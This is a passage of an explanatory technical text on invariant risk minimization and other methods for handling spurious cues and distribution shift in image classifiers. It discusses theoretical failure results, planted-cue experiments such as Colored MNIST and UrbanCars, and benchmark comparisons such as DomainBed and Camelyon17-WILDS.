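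The method's weakness is that some environments have more unavoidable error than others. In the worked example, the invariant rule has errors of 10 and 20, so its variance penalty is large. The only rule with equal errors in both environments puts all its weight on X2, and its error is 1 in each. A strong variance penalty therefore favours the gauge, X2, over the cause, X1. The paper acknowledges that its method does not separate a poor fit from unavoidable noise, and that IRM has the advantage when environments differ in how noisy they are. Invariant causal prediction does no better here, because it requires the errors to follow the same distribution in every environment, so with enough data it rejects even the subset that contains only X1.

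### How many environments it takes

Two environments were enough in the worked example, which has one unstable feature. IRM can fail when there are more unstable features, even with unlimited data from each environment.

Suppose a network must tell cows from camels in pictures that have two unstable features, greenness and brightness. In country A, greenness averages 2 for cows and −2 for camels, while brightness averages 1 and −1. In country B, the two features swap averages. Both features have random scatter of variance 1 in both countries. Their sum therefore averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, with the same scatter. The sum meets IRM's condition, and using it lowers the training error. A model that relies on the sum will fail in a country where cows tend to stand in dark, brown places. Training data from a third country, where greenness and brightness both average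 2 for cows, would reveal the problem because the sum there averages 4. No combination of the two features is stable across all three countries.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove that this pattern is general. They assume that each picture is a linear mix of stable and unstable features, and that each feature follows a bell curve around an average that depends on the label. If there are more training environments than unstable features, any useful solution of the IRM problem uses only stable features, apart from degenerate cases. If there are at least as many unstable features as environments, and the environments' averages are linearly independent, some solution uses unstable features and has a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, so the optimum of the IRM objective is the wrong model. In some environments, a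 solution that uses only unstable features can also beat the invariant predictor.

Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have many more unstable features than environments. An earlier theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues also requires many environments. For d observed variables and features that span r dimensions, it requires about d − r + d/r, or 12 when d is 20 and r is 10. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic. In simulations with ten causal and ten non-causal variables, they trained on only three environments, and IRM estimated the right weights more accurately than ERM in every set-up they tried, often by orders of magnitude. They suspect that in some problems two environments are enough to rule out all but the causal features, but they have not proved when this happens.

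### Failure in the non-linear case

Rosenfeld and colleagues prove a worse result for neural networks. They make the same assumptions about the features but allow almost any way of mixing them into a picture. They then construct a model that uses only the stable features around each training environment, exactly as the ideal invariant predictor would, but uses the same features as ERM everywhere else.

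Almost all the training pictures fall in the familiar territory, so the penalty is tiny. With 100 unstable features and one natural choice for the size of that territory, the model departs from the ideal on only about four in a million training pictures. In a new environment sufficiently far from all the training ones, its predictions match ERM's on nearly every picture. If the unstable features' relationship to the label is reversed there, and ERM's rule was reasonably predictive in every training environment, the error rate can exceed 97%. Rosenfeld and colleagues show that their results extend to risk extrapolation and several other variants.

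The theorem proves that such a model exists and scores almost perfectly on the IRM objective, but not that training a network would produce it. Networks often learn simpler rules than the objective requires, and a model that switches its features off inside certain regions is not simple. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, also note that the construction depends on environments that barely overlap, which lets the model memorise them. Still, an engineer who relies on IRM for a large shift needs more evidence than a low penalty that the network has learned the right features.

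Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the problem would go away if the training environments covered nearly all the conditions the model might meet. But ERM should then do about as well as IRM, which is an argument for using broader data.

### What the gradient penalty misses

Kamath and colleagues found a different problem, which affects IRMv1 even with only two binary inputs and unlimited data. In their example, the answer Y and the inputs X1 and X2 are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. X1 agrees with Y 90% of the time in every environment, while X2 agrees with Y 80% of the time in environment A and 75% in environment B. A good invariant predictor should ignore X2 and predict 0.8 when X1 is +1 and −0.8 when X1 is −1.

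With a very large λ, IRMv1 produces a different rule from the intended one. When the clues agree, it predicts about 0.96 in their direction, and when they disagree, it predicts 0.29 in the direction of X1. ERM predicts 0.94 and 0.45 in the same cases, so the rule that was meant to be invariant depends on X2 more than ERM does. Kamath and colleagues tested the rules in an environment where X2 agrees with Y only 10% of the time. Half the squared error was 0.18 for the intended rule, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the IRMv1 solution. Raising λ from zero moves the model steadily from ERM towards the worse rule.

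This happens because the penalty only tests whether scaling all the predictions up or down together would help, and for the bad rule it wouldn't help in either environment. When the clues disagree, however, the best prediction is 0.38 in environment A and 0.50 in environment B, so no single final rule is best in both. The original two-level version of IRM would therefore reject the bad rule, but the problem doesn't show up in the slope at w = 1. Adding more environments makes no difference if X2 agrees with Y more than 72% of the time in all of them.

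The example has two limits. All three rules follow X1 whenever the clues disagree, so they give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence. The same calculation also gives the intended rule with the proportions that Arjovsky and colleagues used in Colored MNIST, their set of coloured handwritten digits. Kamath and colleagues show that the shortcut in the algebra can fail on a problem very close to the one that motivated it, so each case should be checked, but the shortcut does not always fail.

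Limited data causes further trouble. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which X1 was wrong exactly 25% of the time and changed the error rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, as random sampling might. If the slope must be exactly zero in each environment, the only rule left is to predict zero every time. A λ in the thousands still left some weight on X2 in the gauge example, but an engineer cannot safely keep raising λ, because on real samples a very strong penalty may remove the useful features as well. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

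Even the original form of IRM can select the wrong rule when two rules are invariant. In another of their examples, one rule always has a loss of 0.47, while the other's loss ranges from about 0.455 to 0.50 depending on the environment. Both are invariant because the average answer for a given feature value is the same in every environment. If the second rule's loss happens to be low in all the training environments, it has the lower training error and IRM selects it, although the first rule is better in the worst case.

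Kamath and colleagues also prove a positive result about when stability in training carries over to new environments. If there are finitely many possible inputs and the probabilities are analytic functions of some underlying settings, almost any two distinct environments identify all the predictors that satisfy the original IRM condition. An analytic function's behaviour over a small range determines its behaviour everywhere. Continuity isn't sufficient, because the relation could hold over a range of training conditions and then change just beyond it.

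### When IRM has an advantage over ERM

Despite these failures, IRM can still do better than ERM. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares how much data the two methods need to get close to the best predictor for unseen environments. It uses a version of IRM that tolerates a small penalty, so it does not require exact equality in finite samples.

Under covariate shift, if the training data cover every kind of input and the model can represent the relation between input and answer, both methods eventually learn that relation and need about the same number of examples. This weakens the case for IRM on many image tasks, because photographs that people label by eye mostly fall under covariate shift, as Arjovsky and colleagues largely concede for the example of the cow on the beach.

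IRM has the advantage when the data contain effects of the answer, or features that share a hidden cause with it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that ERM then keeps using those features even with infinite data. In the gauge example, more records would only make the estimate of the 15/16 weight more precise. With enough examples, their version of IRM gets as close as desired to the rule that uses only stable features. The number needed grows with 1/ε², where ε is the penalty allowed.

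The proof assumes that the relation between the stable features and the answer is linear or polynomial, that the data are bounded, and that the model can represent the right rule. For a polynomial of degree p in n input variables, the number of environments required grows like n^p, so 100 variables with squared terms would require roughly 10,000 environments. An earlier version contained an error in the proof of the linear case, which Ahuja and colleagues later corrected without changing their main findings.

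The results of Rosenfeld et al. and Ahuja et al. therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. IRM can succeed where ERM fails when there are many varied environments and the relations are simple. Neither result gives much reason to expect the same from a deep network trained on data from only a few environments, such as three hospitals.

### Which relation should stay the same

In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) argue that IRM also fails on problems with the wrong causal structure. They consider shifts in which a nuisance factor, such as the lighting in a clinic, affects the input but not the answer, and its statistical link to the answer varies from place to place. They prove that such problems fall into three families, each with its own kind of invariance.

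In one family, the answer is a cause of the input. Their example is a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, where the disease produces the visible damage. Good features should have the same distribution in every clinic among patients with the same diagnosis. In another family, the input contains both causes and effects of the answer, as when a model predicts a disease from a large set of medical tests. There, patients with the same feature values should have the same probability of disease everywhere. Peters et al. and Arjovsky et al. look for this second kind of invariance.

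The remaining family covers cases where the nuisance and the answer share a hidden cause, and the answer does not influence the input. Wang and Veitch give the example of predicting whether a reader will judge a product review helpful, based on its text. Cheerful people may write differently and also be more likely to call a review helpful, and book buyers may be more cheerful than people who buy electronics. In these cases, good features should have the same overall distribution in every environment. But the relation between those features and the answer can still change, so Wang and Veitch offer no general guarantee of robust prediction.

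Suppose that in every eye clinic, damaged blood vessels are visible in 90% of patients who have the disease and 10% of those who don't. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, a patient with visible damage has the disease with probability 0.9. In a clinic where 10% are ill, the probability is 0.5. The feature is the right one, but the best final rule differs between the clinics, so IRM penalises it.

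Wang and Veitch propose fixing this case by reweighting the examples so that every environment has the same mix of labels. If both clinics are weighted as if half their patients were ill, damaged vessels indicate disease with probability 0.9 in both, and the penalty disappears. They report that people who use IRM often balance the labels this way without mentioning it, and that the balancing was critical even in the original coloured-digit demonstration. Balancing the labels amounts to making a different assumption about what causes what.

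The repair deals with training, but the model's error in a new clinic still depends on how common the disease is there. Wang and Veitch show that the error can grow only in proportion to the change in label frequencies. They think such changes are often modest, so invariant features should usually help when the label causes the input.

They also prove that data augmentation, a much simpler method, would work for all three families if someone could carry it out completely. Data augmentation makes altered copies of the training examples, such as the same retina under brighter light. Training recovers the best invariant predictor if the copies cover every possible state of the nuisance and never alter anything relevant to the answer, and if the engineer requires the features to be identical across all copies of a picture. This takes no knowledge of the causal structure, but someone must list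 every nuisance in advance, which IRM was supposed to make unnecessary. An incomplete list can still help with the nuisances on it.

Data from the training environments cannot always determine which kind of invariance to use. Engineers can measure from labelled environments whether a feature satisfies any of the three conditions, but different features may satisfy different conditions. In the gauge example, X1 satisfies IRM's condition, because the average of Y for a given X1 is the same whether s is 10 or 20. X2 satisfies the condition for problems in which the answer causes the input, because the gauge scatters around Y in the same way in both environments. A rule based on X2 alone is also excellent if only s ever changes, since its error stays at 1 however large s becomes, but it fails if the gauge breaks. No amount of data from the two training environments is enough to tell whether the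 gauge will break, so someone who knows the gauge has to judge that.

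## Laboratory experiments with planted false cues

In the gauge example, no one could tell from the training data whether the gauge would break. In a laboratory experiment, researchers decide how the cue fails. They make a cue correlate with the answer in the training data, choose the strength of the correlation, and reverse or remove it in the test data. Since little else changes, the drop in accuracy measures how much the model relied on the cue.

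### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to test IRM on images. They gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each picture red or green to match the resulting label, but switched the colour in 20% of the pictures in one training environment, 10% in the other, and 90% in the test environment.

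Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training set, 90% in the other, and 10% at test, while the shape of the digit agrees with it 75% of the time in all three. In the pooled training data, colour is right 85% of the time, and when colour and shape disagree, colour is right in 65% of cases. The most accurate rule for the pooled data is therefore to go by colour alone, which would score 10% at test.

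The design needs the flipped labels because without them shape would always predict the label correctly, and ERM could find a rule that makes no errors in any environment. The flipping also limits any rule that ignores colour to an expected accuracy of at most 75%.

ERM scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test, averaged over ten runs. Its training score is higher than any rule could reach on new pictures, so the network had presumably memorised some examples. IRM scored 70.8% in training, about 17 points below ERM, and 66.9% on the reversed test data, about 50 points above ERM. A model trained by ERM on grey pictures, and so unable to use colour, scored 73.0% at test.

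Arjovsky and colleagues did not specify which cue was false, but they built two environments that differed only in how well colour predicted the label, which is about as clear a hint as IRM could get.

### A repeat with the opposite result

IRM looks much worse in an experiment from October 2026. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (Behnam and Wang, 2026) proposes SaCRL, a method that does not choose one kind of invariance in advance. SaCRL measures how badly the model's features violate each of three conditions, one for each family of problems that Wang and Veitch described. The training penalty then concentrates on whichever condition the features come closest to meeting. Behnam and Wang tested SaCRL on coloured digits with the same three colour frequencies.

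| Method | Test accuracy in 2019 (%) | Test accuracy in 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 17.1 ± 0.6 | 27.2 ± 11.3 |
| IRM | 66.9 ± 2.5 | 21.3 ± 13.2 |
| Risk extrapolation | – | 24.3 ± 12.8 |
| CIRCE | – | 10.3 ± 0.5 |
| SaCRL | – | 45.2 ± 10.0 |
| ERM on grey pictures | 73.0 ± 0.4 | – |

Behnam and Wang conclude that IRM did worse than ERM because it enforces the wrong invariance. In their view, the label causes the colour, so pictures with the same label should have the same distribution of features in every environment.

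This explanation is hard to accept. Shape agrees with the label equally often in both training environments, so it satisfies IRM's condition as well as the one Behnam and Wang consider correct, while colour violates both. Arjovsky and colleagues had noted that a method enforcing the other condition could in principle solve the task equally well. CIRCE enforces that other condition, yet it scored about 10%, which is what a model gets by following colour alone. Behnam and Wang attribute this to a fixed penalty that was too weak under the shared training budget, which could also explain IRM's result.

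The most likely explanation is that the penalty weight, λ, was too small. Behnam and Wang chose weights from 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. In the original design, with exact probabilities and the usual error measure for classification (cross-entropy), the shape-only rule scores better than the ERM rule on the IRMv1 objective only when λ exceeds about 62. When λ is 5, the best rule still follows colour whenever colour and shape disagree. If Behnam and Wang took IRM's weight from the same range, they tested something very close to ERM.

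Their set-up also differed in the number of pictures (5,000 per training environment), the type of network and the number of runs (five). The six-point gap between IRM and ERM is about half the spread between individual runs, so it is weak evidence that IRM was worse. They also don't mention flipping labels. If they did not flip any, shape alone predicted the label perfectly, and ERM's 27.2% would mean that training ended before the network had learned to use shape.

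SaCRL's lead over ERM is more convincing statistically, but its 45.2% accuracy is still below the 50% expected from random guessing. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight using accuracy in the test environment, which usually inflates a method's results. They recommend at least three training environments, but this test has only two. In their own simulations, SaCRL found the right causal structure in 89% of runs with three environments and 71.5% with two.

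The two studies are compatible if IRM works on this problem only with a much larger λ. That would be a serious practical limitation, because an engineer who expects an unknown shift has no reversed test data to tune λ on. Arjovsky and colleagues do not explain how they chose λ for the coloured digits.

### Giving the rare groups more influence

Simpler repairs are available when the engineer knows the false cue. In Waterbirds, the dataset of pasted bird pictures described earlier, bird and background match in 95% of the training images, so ERM can reach a low average error even if it fits the mismatched groups poorly.

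Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, makes the error of the worst group as small as possible instead:

minimise over f: max_g R_g(f),

where R_g is the average error in group g. The usual algorithm works as follows:

1. Someone labels every training picture with both the bird and the background, which sorts the pictures into four groups.
2. All groups start with the same weight.
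3. At each training step, the algorithm multiplies each group's weight by a number that grows with the group's current error, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.
4. It adjusts the network to reduce the weighted error, and returns to step 3.

A group's weight in training grows for as long as the network does badly on it. But a large network can memorise the 56 pictures in the smallest group. The training error on those pictures then falls to zero and the group's weight shrinks, although the network may still misclassify new pictures of the same kind.

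For last-layer retraining, the engineer collects a small set of pictures with group labels and discards pictures from the larger groups until all four groups are the same size. She then fits a new last layer to this set, keeping the earlier layers frozen.

A simple calculation shows why this can be enough. Suppose the frozen layers produce two signals, one that identifies the bird correctly 90% of the time and one that identifies the background perfectly, and that the errors are unrelated. The best last layer weights each signal by the logarithm of its odds of being right about the bird. In the original data, the background matches the bird 95% of the time, so the background signal gets a weight of ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9, while the bird signal gets ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.2. The prediction therefore follows the background whenever the two signals disagree. In the balanced set, the background matches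 the bird only half the time, so its weight is ln(1) = 0. The bird signal keeps its weight of 2.2 and determines every prediction.

Retraining changes only these weights, so it depends on the network's features already containing information about the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that they did in a test with grey backgrounds.

Group DRO requires a background label for every training picture, while last-layer retraining needs labels only for the small set. Just Train Twice needs no group labels in training, but tuning it well still requires some labelled validation data.

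### Two false cues at once

Waterbirds has one planted cue. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) asked in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* what happens to a second cue when a repair targets the first. They built the UrbanCars dataset by pasting photographs of cars onto street or countryside backgrounds and adding a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The model must classify the car as an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. The background and the object each match the car's type in 95% of the training pictures, and both mislead in only 0.25%.

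The table gives accuracy on the training mix and the change in percentage points when one or both cues mislead.

| Method | Training mix (%) | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for one pass | 95.9 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for two passes | 94.6 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
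| Group DRO, background labels only | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels only | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last-layer retraining, background labels only | 97.4 | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Last-layer retraining, object labels only | 97.4 | −19.1 | −8.6 | −64.9 |
| Last-layer retraining, both labels | 89.7 | −10.7 | −6.9 | −45.2 |
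| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Reducing a model's reliance on one false cue made the other more harmful. With background labels only, Group DRO cut the loss from a misleading background to 4.2 points, but the loss from a misleading object grew to 26.9 points, about 2.4 times the loss under ERM with the same tuning. Last-layer retraining also raised the loss from a misleading object, but only by a factor of 1.2. The largest increase came when Li and colleagues gave only object labels to a method that discards training pictures until the labelled groups are balanced. The loss from a misleading background rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points.

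Li and colleagues interpret this as the model relying more on the remaining cue, but part of the effect may have a simpler cause. Under ERM, when only one of the two cues is misleading, the other offsets it, so the prediction depends on the car itself. A repair that removes the background's influence also removes this offset, so a misleading object can override the evidence from the car even if the object's own weight hasn't changed.

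This would also explain why every repair that used labels for one cue improved accuracy when both cues were misleading. Group DRO with background labels reached 39.5% accuracy on those pictures, compared with 29.3% for ERM. Whether the repair was worthwhile therefore depends on which combinations of cues occur in use. By contrast, CutMix, a general-purpose technique that pastes part of one training picture into another, lost far more accuracy than ERM when the background was misleading and also did worse than ERM when both cues were.

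Methods that guess the rare groups from a first model's mistakes had trouble because the network learned the cues at different times. After one pass through the data, the first model's answers agreed with the background in 82.6% of validation pictures and with the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were a little over 70%. Just Train Twice, one of these methods, therefore mainly corrected for the background when the first model was trained for one pass, and for the object when it was trained for two. An engineer who didn't know about both cues would have had no reason to check whether the number of passes changed which cue was corrected.

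When both cues were misleading, naming them raised accuracy from 28.4% under ERM to 75.2% under Group DRO, but only to 44.5% under last-layer retraining. Perhaps the frozen network's features did not separate the car from its surroundings well enough for a new last layer to tell them apart. With a third method, domain-independent training, accuracy did not drop when the cues were misleading, but it was 8.6 points lower than ERM's on the training mix.

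Li and colleagues propose a repair called Last Layer Ensemble, which makes altered copies of the training pictures. For UrbanCars, they swapped backgrounds and objects between the two classes of car. They trained a separate last layer on each kind of copy and one on the originals, all using the same features. Another small classifier estimates which kind of alteration a new picture resembles and weights the last layers accordingly. Accuracy reached 90.8% on pictures where both cues were misleading. The method needs no cue labels for individual pictures, but the engineer must know what the cues are and be able to edit them.

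### A watermark nobody planted

Li and colleagues also found a false cue in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Many of its training pictures of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, apparently left by carton factories, but none of its validation pictures of cartons do. To measure the effect, they put a similar watermark on every validation picture and called the result ImageNet-W. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, a common image network, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. Across the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by an average of 10.7 points, while accuracy on actual cartons rose by an average of 26.7 points.

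Broader training data reduced the problem without removing it. CLIP models, which learn from hundreds of millions to billions of captioned web pictures, lost 3.6 to 4.9 points. Carton pictures in one of those web collections also carry watermarks. A large network of a newer design lost just 3.5 points after training on ImageNet alone, so broader data was not the only thing that helped. The broader data made a clearer difference to how much a watermark helped the model recognise a carton, which was 30 points for that network and 16 for a CLIP model of the same size.

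To repair the model, Li and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 on altered pictures. Adding watermarks at random during training cut the overall loss from 25.4 to 5.8 points. Altering textures or backgrounds reduced reliance on those cues, but each raised the watermark's boost to carton recognition from 30 to 36 points. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so that increase is three pictures. The other side effects on ImageNet were also small, so UrbanCars is stronger evidence that repairing one cue can worsen another.

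Last Layer Ensemble, with alterations for all three cues, reduced the loss from watermarks to 6.2 points and also reduced the losses from changed textures and backgrounds. A single last layer trained on all the altered pictures also improved on ERM for every cue, though usually by less. So most of the gain against watermarks came from including watermarks among the alterations, and the ensemble mainly added to the gains on the other cues.

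Gaps remained even after a repair aimed at every named cue. The ensemble still lost 61 points, down from 69, on pictures whose textures had been replaced with those of paintings. On UrbanCars, where the researchers knew both cues because they had planted them, it lost 5.9 points when both were misleading.

### Too few examples to repair or tune with

These repairs appear to work better when there are many counterexamples to the false cue, but in medicine there may be hardly any. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, April 2026) compared five correction methods when counterexamples were scarce. It used small datasets, both artificial and real, each with one very strong false cue that was just as strong in the validation data. In one dataset, the task was to recognise smiling faces, and the pictures of smiling people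 usually had a bolder watermark.

The comparison included Group DRO, last-layer retraining and three methods that use tools for explaining a network's decisions. One of these three, P-ClArC, finds the direction in the network's internal features that corresponds to the cue and removes it from the features of every picture. Another, RR-ClArC, trains the network further and penalises it if its answer changes when the features move along that direction.

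The third is counterfactual knowledge distillation. A program changes a picture as little as possible until the model's answer flips. If making a watermark fainter is enough to turn "smiling" into "not smiling", the model has been using the watermark. The altered picture then goes into the training set with the correct label, to train the network to ignore the change. This supplies the missing counterexamples, so nobody has to find them in the original data.

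Delzer and Bender found that the explanation-based methods generally did better than the other two, and that counterfactual distillation was the most consistent. These results call for caution because Bender was the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced counterfactual distillation, so a comparison by another group would be stronger evidence. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to a model that was already biased, to compare all the methods on equal terms, whereas engineers normally use it from the start of training.

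All the methods except counterfactual distillation needed group labels, so Delzer and Bender ran each of these methods once with the true labels and once with labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis. This technique makes a heatmap of the parts of each picture that influenced the model's answer, then groups similar heatmaps into clusters. A person can inspect the clusters and notice, for example, that the model relied on the watermark in one of them. The technique easily separated red digits from white ones but did poorly with more complex features and very small groups.

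Tuning was unreliable too. Suppose a validation set has 200 pictures and the false cue holds in 99% of them. Only two pictures go against the cue, so accuracy on them can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a single picture may decide which version of the model the engineer keeps. Earlier studies had plenty of rare-group examples in their validation data, as Kirichenko and colleagues also noted. Delzer and Bender argue that this made the methods look more robust than they are.

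### Planted cues and unknown ones

Experiments with planted cues can show that a method fails, and why. If a repair cannot handle one simple cue that the researchers control completely, there is little reason to trust it with a subtler one. Success is harder to interpret because the researchers usually give the method some information about the cue. In Colored MNIST, this information comes from the difference between the two environments. For the repairs of Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it comes from group labels, edited pictures or balanced validation data. Researchers cannot deliberately provide such information about a cue they do not suspect.

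The UrbanCars runs with labels for only one cue come closest to testing an unknown cue, because the training method got no information about the other. Repairs aimed at the labelled cue gave no general protection, and they increased errors when only the other cue was misleading. Li and colleagues did not test IRM in this way, so the result is little evidence about whether an invariance penalty would have done better. In a stricter experiment, one team would plant several cues and another would train and tune the model without knowing what they were.

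Planted cues are also easier to remove than many natural ones. A program can recolour a digit or swap the street behind a car without changing anything relevant to the answer. It can't do the same with a patient's age, which may be a shortcut for one diagnosis and a real cause of another. And researchers can plant only the cues they think of. Nobody included the ImageNet watermark among their alterations until Li and colleagues noticed it.

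## Comparisons on image benchmarks

For most image benchmarks, researchers gather pictures from several sources without planting a cue. They train a model on all but one source, then measure its accuracy on the one held out. This is closer to what engineers face in practice, because nobody knows beforehand how the held-out source will differ. It also means nobody can be sure that the source contains the kind of shift that invariance methods were built for. ERM is very hard to beat on these benchmarks, and researchers disagree about whether the other methods or the benchmarks are at fault.

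### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty methods for handling unfamiliar environments, but had tested them with different networks and different amounts of tuning. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight such methods with ERM under equal conditions, using a test suite called DomainBed. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had both co-written the paper that introduced IRM, so they had no obvious reason to want the method to fail.

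DomainBed contains seven datasets. Colored MNIST is the coloured-digit problem described earlier, and Rotated MNIST turns the digits by a different angle in each environment. The other five use real pictures. One uses the camera-trap images from Beery and colleagues, with each location as an environment. Another, PACS, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories.

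With the cartoons in PACS as the hidden environment, the test works like this:

1. Split the pictures from each environment 80/20, keeping the smaller part for choosing settings.
2. Draw 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and IRM's penalty weight λ, and train a model with each on the photographs, paintings and sketches.
3. Keep one of the 20 models, using a rule fixed in advance.
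4. Measure its accuracy on the cartoons.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid each environment in turn and gave every method the same 20 tries. They repeated the whole study three times with fresh random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. The table gives percentage accuracy in the hidden environments under three rules for choosing the model.

| Data used to choose the model | ERM, all datasets | IRM, all datasets | Best rival, all datasets | ERM, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
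|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused pictures from the training environments | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Each training environment, held out in turn | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 (MMD) | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Pictures from the hidden environment | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 (MMD) | 58.5 | 70.2 |

CORAL and MMD both push the network's features towards the same distribution in every environment, using different measures of distance. No method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any rule. IRM's one-point deficit in the first row comes mostly from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% against ERM's 41.2%. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 71.1% and ERM 71.3%.

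For the published version of the paper, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) extended the comparison to fourteen methods and 58,000 models. Again no method beat ERM by more than one point, and no improvement was statistically significant. With three repetitions, a small real advantage could easily go undetected, but not an advantage as large as the 50 points IRM had gained on coloured digits in its original demonstration. They advised engineers to use ERM or CORAL.

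### Choosing a setting without seeing the new environment

IRM's results on Colored MNIST depend heavily on how the model is selected. When the test environment is the one where colour predicts the label correctly only 10% of the time, a model that follows colour scores about 85% on held-out images from the two training environments, and a model that follows shape scores about 75%. Selecting the model with the higher score therefore keeps the colour model, which fails in the test environment because the colours are reversed. Even if one of 20 values of λ, IRM's penalty weight, produced a shape model, this rule would discard it.

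The scores in the table fit this account. When either of the other environments is hidden, the training data include the reversed colours, so colour predicts the label poorly and even ERM should score close to 75%. Both methods averaged 52%, which matches two scores of about 73% and one of 10%. If the first two scores stay at 73% when the engineer can use pictures from the hidden environment to choose a model, IRM reached about 65% on the reversed colours and ERM about 30%. IRM can therefore find a much better rule on this problem, but someone needs labelled pictures from the new environment to recognise it.

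Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this last rule a valid way to benchmark, although they limited each method to 20 evaluations on the hidden environment. An engineer who had pictures from that environment could also train on them. IRM's higher average under this rule comes from Colored MNIST alone; on the other six datasets, IRM was 1.8 points behind ERM.

Tuning on a held-out training environment gave lower averages for every method, although it seems to mimic an unknown shift better. It would not help IRM on Colored MNIST because the dataset has only three environments. With one held out for the final test and another for tuning, only one is left for training, and IRM's penalty needs at least two to compare.

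The selection rule may also partly explain the near-tie between methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that most of the rival methods become ERM at certain settings, such as a penalty weight of zero. If a strong penalty lowers accuracy on images like those in training, choosing by that accuracy will tend to select a model trained with a weak one. Part of the comparison is then between ERM and something very close to it. The methods would still have this problem in practice, because an engineer facing an unknown shift has to use a similar selection rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without its own selection rule is incomplete.

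Another approach is to estimate a model's accuracy in a new environment without labeled data from that environment. *ODP Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that most do well on synthetic image corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts, where engineers would need them most.

### Tumours in another hospital

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about their own datasets. They wrote that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect and label a few, and they suggested medical images from different hospitals as a more realistic test. *WILDS* (2020) provided a more realistic benchmark, built from shifts that occur in use. It grew to ten datasets, and the *WILDS* slides list what changes in each, such as the camera location for animal photographs or the time and region for satellite images.

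In Camelyon17-WILDS, the training and test images come from different hospitals. The model must decide whether the central part of a 96-by-96-pixel image of lymph-node tissue contains any breast cancer tumour. Hospitals prepare, stain and scan tissue differently, so the same kind of tumour can look different from one hospital to another. The data come from an earlier contest, which did not test for a shift between hospitals because its training and test sets both included slides from all five.

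*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports a training set of 302,436 squares from 30 slides, ten from each of three hospitals. A second set of 33,560 squares from the same slides measures accuracy on familiar data, and 85,054 squares from ten slides at a fourth hospital measure it after the shift. Tumours appear in half of the squares in each set, so accuracy can't change merely because cancer is more common in one of them.

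The final test's 85,054 squares come from only ten slides, about 8,500 from each. Squares from the same slide have the same staining and come from the same piece of tissue, so they are far from independent. A model that does badly on one slide can lose several points on the whole test, and a small difference in training may determine whether this happens. A gap of a few points between two methods is therefore weak evidence about how they would compare at a sixth hospital, even though it would be significant if the squares were independent.

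*Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2022) splits each method's error into parts to find where it came from. On Colored MNIST, methods failed because they made the features invariant only across the training environments. On Camelyon17, enforcing invariance made the features less useful for a hospital not seen in training. A stronger invariance penalty might help with the first problem but would probably make the second worse.

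Some later methods have much better reported results. Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021) claim gains of up to 30 percentage points over earlier methods on a group of benchmarks that includes Camelyon17-WILDS, and one public listing gives their method 93.3% at the test hospital. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses one branch of a network for the object and another for the style of the picture, and reports results on DomainBed that compare favourably with those of the best existing methods. Most of these figures come from the methods' inventors. Before DomainBed, such figures also showed many methods beating ERM, but the lead disappeared when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tuned all the methods equally.

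### Stronger pretrained networks

Much of ERM's success on DomainBed came from the network it started with. For the five datasets of real pictures, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, while some earlier work had used the smaller ResNet-18. They also randomly altered the training pictures by cropping them, changing their colours or turning some grey. With these ordinary improvements, ERM averaged 81.9% on four datasets, compared with 81.6% for the best previously published method on each dataset.

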